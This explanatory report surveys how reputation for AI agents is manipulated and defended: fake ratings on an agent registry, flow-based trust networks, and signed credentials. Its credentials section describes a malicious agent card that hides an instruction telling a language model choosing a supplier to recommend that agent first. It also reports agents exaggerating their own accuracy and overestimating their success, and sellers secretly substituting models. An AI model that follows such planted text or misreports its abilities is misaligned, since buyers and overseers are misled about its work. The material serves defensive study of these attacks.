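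Ratings in the registry are not comparable because reviewers can enter almost any number and choose their own tags for it. The number may be a score out of 100, a score out of five, a yes or no, or an income in dollars. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. If nine customers rate an agent 80 and a tenth record is $1,640 in revenue, the agent's average is 236. Even ratings with the same tag may not be comparable. Values tagged "review" on Ethereum ranged from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a 100-point scale.

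The average also has a breakdown point of zero. The contract accepts positive or negative values up to 10³⁸, so a single rating can move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to any realistic target τ. The attacker needs to enter

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack, but an attacker could still add several ratings of 100. The number needed is

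n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to tags that appeared to use a 100-point scale. The median agent needed only one extra rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Most agents are this easy to promote because they have few ratings. The average was two per rated agent on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BSC.

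Few ratings come with any evidence of an interaction. Reviewers can attach a file with proof of payment or a reference to a task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BSC had neither. For example, *Feedback #1* (2026), a record in Quicknode's registry explorer, gives an agent on Ethereum 100 for privacy, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Another Quicknode record shows that a different agent, on Base, had received the same score a day earlier with exactly the same comment, which contains nothing about either agent.

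A reviewer might have paid for a service without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made any USDC transfer of the kind that x402 uses. The others wrote 94.9% of the ratings, and they can't have used x402 to pay the agents in USDC from the address they reviewed from during the study. They could still have used a free service or paid another way, so their ratings weren't necessarily all invented.

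Manipulation is also extremely cheap, since a rating costs only the transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Lifting an agent above 90 has the same median cost, because the median agent needs only one extra rating.

Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with what agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents with at least one confidently attributed payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. These totals are weaker evidence of what an attacker would gain, because a better score brings in money only if buyers consult it, and the study did not examine whether manipulated scores caused any losses. But an attacker wouldn't need to gain much. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web4 Agent Economy* that x402 payments on Base averaged $0.055 over the 30 days to early August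 2026. A seller that took one such payment and delivered nothing could buy about 20 ratings at the May price.

### Does a shared funder prove coordination?

A new address normally can't rate anyone until someone sends it money for the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. If A funded reviewer B, and B funded reviewer C, B and C belong to the same group. This rule flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base as Sybil identities.

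However, reviewers who don't know each other can share a funder. An exchange may pay many customers' withdrawals from one wallet, and an app may send each new user a little money for fees. Xiong and colleagues ignored funders that were smart contracts, which they regarded as shared infrastructure, but they describe no such exception for exchange wallets. If 300 strangers withdrew money from the same exchange wallet and then rated agents, the rule could flag all 300.

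Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked at how the groups behaved, which in some cases is much stronger evidence than the funding link alone. On BSC, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Almost three-quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and the group submitted 6,295 of them in its busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers who shared a funder all rated the same three agents, on average more than three times each, and 89% of their ratings were 100.

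On Base, 80 addresses each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those addresses never made another transaction. The addresses got their money through a smart contract. The funding rule does not count money that arrives this way, so it can also miss groups that do coordinate.

These cases support the overall figure for BSC better than the one for Ethereum. The BSC group, whose behaviour was clearly automated, wrote about 77% of all flagged ratings on that blockchain. The Ethereum group wrote only about 7% of the flagged ratings on its blockchain. Xiong and colleagues report repeated scores and tags among the largest groups in general, but they do not say what share of all flagged reviewers behaved this way.

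Even proof that raters coordinated wouldn't show that their ratings were dishonest. A company might use many addresses to test agents automatically and publish accurate results, and many of the tags on Base do concern risk checks. A buyer should count such ratings as one opinion instead of hundreds, but that opinion may still be useful.

### What remains without the flagged ratings

Xiong and colleagues then removed every rating by a flagged reviewer and recalculated the averages. The last row of the table covers only agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers.

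| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings removed | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that lost at least one rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in average rating | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On BSC and Base, a buyer who distrusted all flagged reviewers would have no ratings left for most agents. If some of those reviewers were independent, the true loss would be smaller.

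Removing flagged reviewers' ratings lowered scores on Ethereum, so these reviewers had generally raised them. Their ratings were unusually common among Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service. They affected 81% of these agents, and removing them lowered the median score by 15.9 points. This pattern fits deliberate promotion of agents that buyers can hire. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated at least 94% of agents in every category, including those without a file, which looks more like automated mass rating.

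Scores on BSC rose after the flagged reviewers were removed, but this doesn't show that they were slandering anyone. The largest group mostly gave ratings of 70, which would lower an average of 90 but could still help an agent that had no ratings. The BSC change also comes from only 154 agents, and on every blockchain the averages combine ratings that may use different scales.

The registry kept growing after the study. On 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains. Base had 418,959 of the ratings, more than three times the number Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. The growth rate is uncertain because Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public interface that listed only 11,705 ratings on BSC, where Xiong and colleagues had already found 29,444. Jin and colleagues also did not look for coordinated reviewers, so their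 data don't show whether the flagged share has changed.

### How the registry could change

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide empty identities. They also recommend giving each tag a fixed unit and range, and defining one tag for overall ratings. These changes would make the records easier to compare, but an attacker could still submit false ratings on the correct scale.

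A proposed defense would replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme ratings, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would protect agents with many honest ratings, but most agents have only a few. Five false ratings are enough to control the median for an agent with four honest ones, and they cost about $0.014 in total on Base.

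Another recommendation is to require each rating to refer to a payment or completed task that others can verify. The contract would have to check this evidence, because reviewers can currently enter whatever they like. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment and the same share of those without any evidence. Checking payments would prevent free false ratings, but members of a collusion ring could still pay one another. Xiong and colleagues would also make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if their rating is successfully disputed.

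Finally, they propose grouping reviewers by funder or verified identity and capping each group's influence. The ban on owners rating their own agents would also extend to the owner's whole group. When the grouping is wrong, a cap would do less harm than deleting ratings, because innocent reviewers would lose only some influence. A cap would also sharply reduce the effect of repeated ratings. The 20 reviewers in the BSC group wrote an average of 70 ratings for each agent they rated, and a cap could reduce these to the weight of one.

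Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these changes, and attackers would adapt to them. An attacker could, for example, fund each new identity with a separate withdrawal from a large exchange. If the registry exempted exchange wallets, the cap would not apply to these identities, but without an exemption, thousands of unrelated customers might together have only as much influence as one reviewer.

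## Can a trust network limit what fake identities gain?

A trust network can limit what fake identities gain if each link carries only a limited amount of trust and agents receive trust only through these links. An attacker can create as many identities as it likes, but together they receive no more trust than honest agents have extended to the group. How well this protects buyers depends on how hard it is to win honest agents' trust, and systems that use this idea make different assumptions about how hard that is.

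### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Suppose Alice, a buyer, trusts Bob up to $10 and Carol up to $6. Bob trusts a supplier, Dan, up to $7, and Carol trusts Dan up to $8. Carol has also made a small purchase from Mallory, an attacker, and trusts Mallory up to $3.

The maximum flow from Alice to Dan is the most trust that can pass along all routes at once without exceeding the capacity of any link. Here it is $13, with $7 going through Bob and $6 through Carol. A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no route from Alice to Dan. The link from Bob to Dan and the link from Alice to Carol form a cut with a total capacity of $7 + $6 = $13. All the trust that reaches Dan has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of the smallest cut. The maximum flow always equals that capacity, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

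Only $3 of Alice's trust can reach Mallory. Mallory could register 1,000 more identities and record $1 million of trust between each pair, but every route to them would still cross Carol's $3 link. The limit holds even if Alice doesn't know which identities are fake. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the calculation starts from Alice.

However, the limit holds for the whole group only if its members must share the flow. If Alice calculates a separate maximum flow for each identity, all 1,001 of them score $3. To enforce a joint limit, a system must either calculate one flow for everybody or use up capacity whenever Alice deals with one of them. If only Carol knows an honest newcomer, the narrow cut would restrict that newcomer as much as it restricts Mallory.

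### Advogato

Levien and Aiken (1998) worked out in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* how well a trust rule in their framework could resist attack at best, and showed that a rule based on network flow reaches that limit. Even this best case is weak because such rules judge accounts one at a time, as Levien (2004) explained in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*. If some accepted account has only three endorsers, an attacker who takes over those three members can get any number of fakes accepted by giving each one the same three endorsements.

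Levien's website Advogato, a forum for free-software developers that opened in November 1999, instead calculated one flow for all accounts. Members certified one another, and trust started from a fixed seed. Each account had a capacity that fell with its distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) lists capacities of 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away and 50 for accounts three steps away. An account used up one unit of trust to be accepted and could pass on the rest. A member with a capacity of 50 who mistakenly certified an attacker could therefore let in at most 49 fakes.

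Levien assumed that attackers do not control links from honest accounts to bad ones. He reported very little spam or abuse on the site, which then had more than 1,000 active accounts. But some members certified others carelessly. Ruderman describes a fake account called "rms", whose owner claimed to be Richard Stallman, a leader of the free software movement. The account collected 288 certifications at the highest level, including one from a member who was fairly sure that the owner was not Stallman.

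Ruderman also found a flaw in the proof. Capacities depend on distance from the seed, which an attacker can shorten. Suppose the attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1. Under the proof, the attacker appears to be limited to 399 fakes. But if the member near the seed certifies one of the attacker's accounts, and that account certifies the 400 distant members, their capacities rise to 25. The limit becomes 399 + 400 × 24, or 9,999, although the number of fakes that get in also depends on how much trust reaches those members. In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a post about the flaw, Ruderman estimated that routing the attack through the attacker's own account makes it at most four times as difficult as having the deceived member near the seed certify the others directly.

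### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard and its successor, SybilLimit, do not need a common seed. *SybilLimit* (2008), by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, starts from a social network whose links represent trust between people. An attack edge is a link between an honest member and a fake identity. An attacker can easily create fake identities but has to win a real person's trust for each attack edge, so even a huge group of fakes may have only a few links to honest members.

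In SybilGuard, each member sends out a random route, which is a long walk along the links of the network. Each member fixes in advance which link a route leaves by, depending on the link it arrives by, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. A member accepts a second member if their routes meet and the member at the meeting point has the second member's identity on record. Routes from fakes can reach honest members only across an attack edge, which is a link between a fake and an honest member. Routes that cross the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each route can register only one identity, so the length of the routes limits how many fakes honest members accept through each attack edge.

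In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge (a relationship between the attacker and an honest member), and SybilLimit accepted about 10. SybilGuard's limit fails above about 15,000 attack edges, while SybilLimit's holds up to about 100,000. Yu and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges for its fakes to outnumber honest members under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

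Both methods assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that a fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough in data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from a database of computer science papers. A small, isolated group of honest members may still have trouble getting accepted because, like a group of fakes, it has few links to everyone else.

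This approach is harder to apply to AI agents because they don't have friends. The network would have to record trust between their owners, and Yu and colleagues say their method relies on much stronger trust than a history of transactions provides. SybilLimit also limits only the number of fakes accepted, not how much each can take. If every accepted fake could steal $1,000, one carelessly made link could cost honest members about $10,000.

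### Bazaar

Bazaar, a system for online marketplaces, limits how much money fake accounts can steal. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) cites an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented positive feedback for them and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. The system links accounts that have traded with each other, and the weight of each link is the total value of their successful deals. Before each sale, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller through these links, and flags the sale as potentially fraudulent if the flow is less than the price.

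If the sale goes ahead, the marketplace holds that amount of capacity. For a $10 purchase, it might hold $2 on a route through one trading partner and $8 on a route through another. Positive feedback releases the hold and adds a direct $10 link between buyer and seller. Negative feedback makes the hold permanent. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or none, the marketplace releases the hold without adding a link.

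Pending sales use up capacity, so a seller can't take payment from many buyers at once before the first complaints arrive. Post and colleagues show that a group of cheats can steal at most the total value of its successful deals with honest users. Invented deals within the group don't raise this limit.

A cheat can still profit within the limit by building trust and then defecting. A seller with a 25% margin who completes $1,000 of honest sales earns $250 and may then be able to steal $1,000. The links also have no direction, so a cheat can strengthen them by buying from honest sellers and reselling the goods.

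Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of trade in five categories on eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases worth about £125 million. Bazaar would have flagged more than £164,000 of sales that later received negative feedback, while rarely interfering with honest users. Some of those sales may not have been frauds, since honest sellers also get complaints about lost parcels and misunderstandings.

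### Anduin's payment graph

*Anduin* uses flow to help a buyer choose a provider, and needs only records of agents' past payments. Researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, collected records of 66.1 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million. Their graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other, and each link shows how much a buyer has paid a provider. In the main tests, the links cover the previous 90 days.

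To rate a provider that the buyer has never used, the system follows routes of three links. Each route runs from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the candidate. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. A large customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the candidate, and a small customer has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to turn this evidence into a rating:

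- The flow rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to the candidate. The buyer's own $4 link is the narrowest point, so the rating is 4.
- The summed rating calculates the flow through each customer separately and adds the results. The large customer contributes 4 and the small one 1, so the rating is 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's $4 link by the number of customers who have paid both providers, which is two, and then calculates the maximum flow. The large customer can now pass on its full $8, so the rating is 8.

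The paper proves that an attacker's rating cannot exceed what the attacker has paid honest providers. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so every route from a buyer to that provider must pass through a fake customer. A fake customer can join a route only by paying a provider that the buyer already uses. The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of those providers and so doesn't get this money back.

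If the fakes have paid the known providers m dollars in total, those payments form a cut with a capacity of m, so neither the flow rating nor the amplified rating can exceed m. The summed rating can't either, because each fake adds at most what it has paid. If both customers in the example were fakes, the attacker would have spent $9 to get a rating of 4, 5 or 8. Splitting the $9 among 1,000 fakes could not raise any of the ratings above 9.

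### Anduin and collaborative filtering

The paper tests the ratings on 813 buyers who each paid a new provider in the 30 days after 21 June 2026. Each method ranked an average of about 381 candidates per buyer, using only earlier payments. For both top-one precision and AUC, the right answer is the new provider that the buyer paid next.

The researchers added a fake provider to the records and calculated the least an attacker with unlimited fake buyers would have to spend to bring that provider to a given rank for all 813 buyers.

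| Rating | Top-one precision | AUC | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | 0.807 | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | 0.749 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | 0.880 | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | 0.758 | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | 0.871 | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | 0.869 | $8,259 | $554 |

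Collaborative filtering is a standard way to recommend products. In this test, it counts how many customers of the buyer's known providers have also paid the candidate. A fake customer who has spent one cent counts as much as a real one who has spent hundreds of dollars, so an attacker pays little more than transaction fees. The amplified rating is almost as accurate, with top-one precision lower by about three buyers out of 813. Under it, an attacker must pay 23 times as much to reach first place and 11 times as much to reach the top 25.

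A fake can reach the top 25 by overall usage for only $310. Overall usage seems very secure only when judged by first place, where a fake would have to match the busiest provider's millions of payments. The flow rating is expensive to manipulate at every rank, but for 78% of buyers it gave several candidates the same rating. It also can't exceed the buyer's own past spending.

### What Anduin's test and proof leave out

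Accuracy in this test means predicting which provider a buyer pays next, and that provider may be neither honest nor good. The payment records in *Anduin* contain no complaints, so a provider that takes $50 and delivers nothing gets the same link as one that does the work. Repeat purchases would suggest satisfaction, but 51% of the links rest on a single payment. An AUC of 0.869 here is therefore not comparable with one from a test that separates honest agents from deceivers. The test also covers only a small, active part of the market, since just 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the records made any payment in the following 30 days.

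The $8,259 cost of first place is about a fifth of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers together spent in 90 days. One buyer spent $12,612 of this. Reaching first place for this buyer alone costs $291 under the amplified rating and $1.86 under collaborative filtering. A cheat that then took 3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days would recover the $291. The real cost may be lower, because the attacker receives services for its payments to honest providers and may be able to use or resell them.

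The proof limits each provider's rating separately. Once the fake customers have paid the known providers, they can support 25 of the attacker's providers as easily as one, because payments among the attacker's own accounts cost only fees. All 25 would then have the same rating, so an attacker that can afford to rank first may be able to fill a buyer's whole shortlist for little more money.

The limit can fail completely if the attacker owns a provider that the buyer already uses, and the attacker could attract the buyer by offering a cheap, honest service. Suppose the buyer has paid such a service $4. The attacker has 1,000 fake customers pay the service $4 each, gets the money back, and has each of them pay $4 to a second provider it owns. At the test's average fee of $0.017, these 2,000 payments cost $34. The second provider's summed and amplified ratings rise to 4,000. Its flow rating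 stays at 4, because only the buyer can increase what the buyer has paid. But the flow rating put the right provider first for fewer than 5% of buyers.

The proof doesn't cover build-then-defect either. Once honest buyers have paid the attacker's provider for real work, their payments support its rating without costing the attacker anything. When the provider starts to cheat, its victims' payments raise the rating further, and the earlier payments keep supporting it until they are more than 90 days old.

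Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider, instead of the dollars paid, would at least stop an agent from building a record in one afternoon. It also raised the amplified rating's top-one precision to 25.5%. The paper gives no dollar cost for attacking this version, because the attacker would mainly have to wait.

A buyer without any payment history gets no ratings, and the paper suggests that such a buyer start from a curated list of providers. Even among the 813 buyers, about 9% chose a new provider that no three-link route reached.

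### AgentValve's payment limits

Anduin ranks providers, while *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, uses flow to limit how much money buyers can put at risk. It adapts Bazaar's holds to a market without an operator. Software outside the blockchain searches for routes from buyer to provider. A smart contract then checks the routes' capacity, transfers the payment and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two payments can't rely on the same trust.

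Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's group, each worth $10, so the cut has a capacity of $20. If an honest buyer pays one of the fakes $15 through these links, only $5 remains for all the attacker's identities together. A complaint from the buyer permanently removes the $15 of capacity. A good report releases it and adds a $15 link from the buyer to that fake. If the buyer gives a neutral report or misses the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and adds no link.

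The guarantee is that honest agents' exposure at any one moment can't exceed the capacity of their links to the attacker's group. Exposure includes payments that still await a report and any further payments the contract would allow. Unlike Bazaar's links, these links have a direction, so a cheat can't raise its limit as a seller by buying from honest agents. It has to do work that honest buyers approve of, and a thousand jobs at $0.05 each add only $50.

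New providers can get their first link by paying a non-refundable fee. A $50 fee buys $50 of capacity from one of the market's founding agents, which the design assumes to be honest. Spreading the fee over many identities buys no extra capacity.

The experimenters placed up to 10,000 fake identities behind a fixed set of links, and exposure stayed at the combined capacity of those links. Payment rules based on the number or value of positive reports authorised 10,000 times as much. The fakes could not gain new links in this test, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforces the limit.

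A malicious buyer can also use complaints to destroy capacity between honest agents, by routing payments through them and complaining each time. To get into the network, the attacker must first pay honest providers. If the contract limits routes to H links, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity. In a network based on real transfers, selected attackers destroyed an average of $3.60 per dollar when routes could have up to eight links. The calculation ignores refunds, which would make the attack cheaper.

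Honest agents may also be unable to pay one another because the network is too sparse. *AgentValve* tested a network built from Ethereum transfers between owners of agents registered under ERC-8004, treating every transfer as if the payer had been satisfied. Only 1.8% of possible payer-payee pairs had any route between them. Of 100 attempted payments between pairs that did have a route, *AgentValve* admitted only half, even with up to ten links per route and eight routes per payment. In 44 cases, no combination of routes could have carried the payment. Removing the most heavily used link disconnected 12% of the connected pairs. In denser artificial networks, the same route limits allowed at least 99% of payments.

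A payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. That is little on a $100 job but roughly 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of $0.01. Most repeat customers could use a direct link, and 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties who had dealt with each other before. A payment split over eight separate routes of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36.

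The guarantee does not limit losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the provider can use it to cheat again. A malicious buyer can also reserve capacity, leave no report, and reserve it again after the deadline, which blocks honest buyers for as long as the attack continues. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to detect bad work, but it would also let each malicious reservation block honest buyers for longer.

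## Do credentials and skill records show what an agent can do?

Payment limits reduce what a buyer can lose to an unfamiliar agent, but the buyer still needs to know whether the agent can do the job. The agent can offer credentials or a record of past work as evidence. A valid credential proves who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true when signed, is still true, or concerns the task at hand. A record of verified work is better evidence, but a system can misuse it by treating success at one skill as proof of another.

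### What a signature proves

An issuer signs a credential with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The main standard for such credentials, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), became official in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. An earlier draft, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), warns that a credential can pass every check and still contain false claims.

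*AgentDID* (2026), a design for agent identities, includes a sample credential for an agent that scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents. The agent scored 0.75 for using tools in an online shop and 0.68 for operating a computer. The credential also links to the full report and includes a digital fingerprint of the test data. Suppose a buyer wants this agent to handle customer refunds.

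| What the buyer can check | What the buyer still has to assume |
|---|---|
| The issuer signed the score and nobody has changed it | The issuer ran the test honestly |
| The seller controls the identity named in the credential | The model that took the test is still in use |
| The test data match the fingerprint | The agent had not practised on those data |
| The test covered shopping and computer use | Skill at those tasks carries over to refunds |

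Some credentials prove even less. In *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed registry, an agent earns the status "Verified" by performing a representative task on protected hardware that can prove which program ran. The status shows that the agent can produce checkable results for its type of task, but not how often those results are right. An agent that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single task.

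### Fabricated claims

Many agents describe their own skills without a credential from any issuer. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could find and hire one another. Each agent using the protocol publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it, but signing the card is optional.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read them all and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card claimed "94.7% accuracy" for an agent called Einstein and included an instruction to recommend that agent first for certain cryptocurrency tasks. A language model choosing a supplier might follow that instruction.

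Language models can also screen cards for such text. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless cards. However, the models and the human readers judged only the text. A false claim of 95% accuracy can look the same as a true one, so a harmless card may still belong to an incompetent agent.

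False claims can make a buyer worse off than choosing at random, according to a simulation in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026). Ten agents had true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Over 100 tasks, choosing at random produced an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the agent with the highest claim produced 0.55, because an exaggerator won every task. Choosing by "attested" quality produced 0.95.

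The "attested" scores were the agents' true quality, so 0.95 is what a perfectly accurate and honest issuer would achieve. Prakash proposes labelling each score by its origin, for example as the agent's own claim or an outside benchmark result, but has not built a system for issuing the attestations.

Self-reported scores aren't always this harmful. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Choosing agents by their claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, most of which had at least 30% exaggerators and medium or large exaggerations. When exaggerations were small, choosing by claims could still work better than choosing at random.

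A test with real models also showed a smaller effect. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences. The limited version claimed the highest quality. Over ten reasoning tasks, choosing by claimed quality scored 8.9 out of 10, while choosing by attested quality scored 9.3, the same as choosing at random. Ten tasks are too few to settle the matter, and Claude Sonnet was both the judge and a candidate.

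### Why unverified claims discourage good work

If buyers can't tell good agents from bad ones, they will pay both about the same, and an agent's owner has little reason to spend money on reliability. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the idea to agents' descriptions of themselves.

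A test can solve the problem if it is cheap for reliable agents and expensive for unreliable ones to pass. Let g be the extra income from being recognised as reliable. A reliable agent pays c_H to pass the test, and an unreliable agent pays c more. Only reliable agents have a reason to take the test if

c_H ≤ g < c_H + c

Suppose being recognized as reliable is worth $370 to an agent. If a reliable agent can pass a test for $100 and an unreliable one needs $500, only the reliable one will take it. If both can pass for $100, both will take it, and a buyer learns nothing from the result. If the test costs a reliable agent $400 and an unreliable one $500, neither will take it.

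Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which agents succeed 92% of the time if their owners invest in reliability and 55% if they don't, so g is 0.37. Half of the owners invest at the start. Without tests, almost all of them stop within a few rounds, and buyers get 55% reliability. When faking reliability costs 1.5 times g, 58% of owners invest, and buyers who choose by the test results get nearly 92%. The market switches from one outcome to the other when the cost of faking equals g.

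The difference grows when agents delegate to one another. If five agents with 55% reliability each do one step of a job, all five steps succeed only 5% of the time. If the agents are 92% reliable and a check catches half of the errors at each step, all five steps succeed over 80% of the time. Both figures assume independent errors, but agents built on similar models may fail at the same tasks.

Mittal used a simulation, not data from a live market. The simulation contains no language models, and its success rates and testing costs are assumed, so it shows how the argument works but not that real tests meet the condition. The cost of faking competence would also depend on whether an agent that is caught can return under a new identity.

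### Honest overclaiming

Agents also overstate their abilities without planning to deceive. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three now-outdated models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, an agent built on the same model inspected the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
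|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by up to 15 percentage points. A second model's opinion helped little, because when the models predicted success or failure before starting work, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

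Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. Some became less overconfident after failing at similar tasks, but others did not.

People who write software also sometimes describe it inaccurately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions of tools for language models with the tools' code. They found a mismatch in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or about 10%, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. The most common fault, in 35% of the mismatches, was that the description included something the code didn't do. For example, one tool was described as asking the user for approval before placing a financial order, but its code placed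 the order immediately.

Shi and colleagues note that such errors in descriptions often come from outdated documentation or careless wording. Punishing lies would do little to prevent these errors, because the developer may not know the description is wrong. Checking descriptions against the code, or testing the agent, catches both lies and mistakes.

### Issuers with something to gain

An issuer that colludes with an agent can sign a false score, and the signature will be valid. It can also mislead buyers with a real score by testing the agent repeatedly and signing only the best result. An agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks has a 17% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten on one test. Over ten such tests with different questions, it has an 84% chance of reaching eight at least once.

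Mittal proposes that issuers publish the details of each test in a permanent log so that anyone can run it again. Rerunning a test would expose an invented score, but it wouldn't show whether the issuer had picked the test on which the agent did best. To prevent such selection, issuers would have to log each test before running it or let someone else choose the questions. Mittal acknowledges that a log doesn't reveal subtle bias in the choice of tests.

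Buyers can also compare an issuer's scores with how well the agents perform for them, and give less weight to issuers whose scores are usually too high. A colluding issuer could still profit until buyers had enough results to notice.

AIUC-1, a certification for businesses that sell AI agents, illustrates the conflicts of interest. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. The seller chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to use. The company wrote the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified sellers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

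The insurance may also encourage strict testing, since the company loses money if the agents it insures cause damage. None of this shows that any AIUC-1 certificate is wrong. A buyer should check which agent, model version and tools the audit covered.

### When the model changes after the test

A credential can become outdated as soon as an operator changes the model, and some sellers run a different model from the one they advertise. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their answers differed statistically from those of the real models. In another audit, 11 of 24 services from resellers failed an identity check. The auditors found cases where a reseller had replaced the advertised model entirely, such as GPT-5 with the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

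The Llama figure may include honest sellers, because the method behind it compares the wording of answers, and that wording also changes when a seller adds hidden instructions to a model. When Wang and colleagues tested the method on unchanged models with added instructions, it misidentified them as different models 67% of the time.

The AgentProv method identifies a model by its preferences among tools that do the same job. It offers the model several such tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. With 1,000 requests to each model, AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 models, and added instructions caused false alarms in only 7% of cases. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the advertised model for comparison. A match shows that the agent uses the advertised model, but not that the agent is good at a particular job.

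An operator can make detection harder by switching models only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this as the hard case for auditors, since a small share of substitutions saves the operator money and leaves most answers unchanged. If 5% of requests go to a cheaper model, ten test requests have a 60% chance of all reaching the advertised one.

Credentials can also state when they stop being valid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes an expiry date and a list of changes that void the credential, such as a new model or the removal of an important safeguard. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes certificates that name the model version and contain a fingerprint of the agent's tools. If the fingerprint changes, the agent loses access until it gets a new certificate. But for tools with secret code, the fingerprint covers only the public description,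 so the owner could change the code without voiding the certificate.

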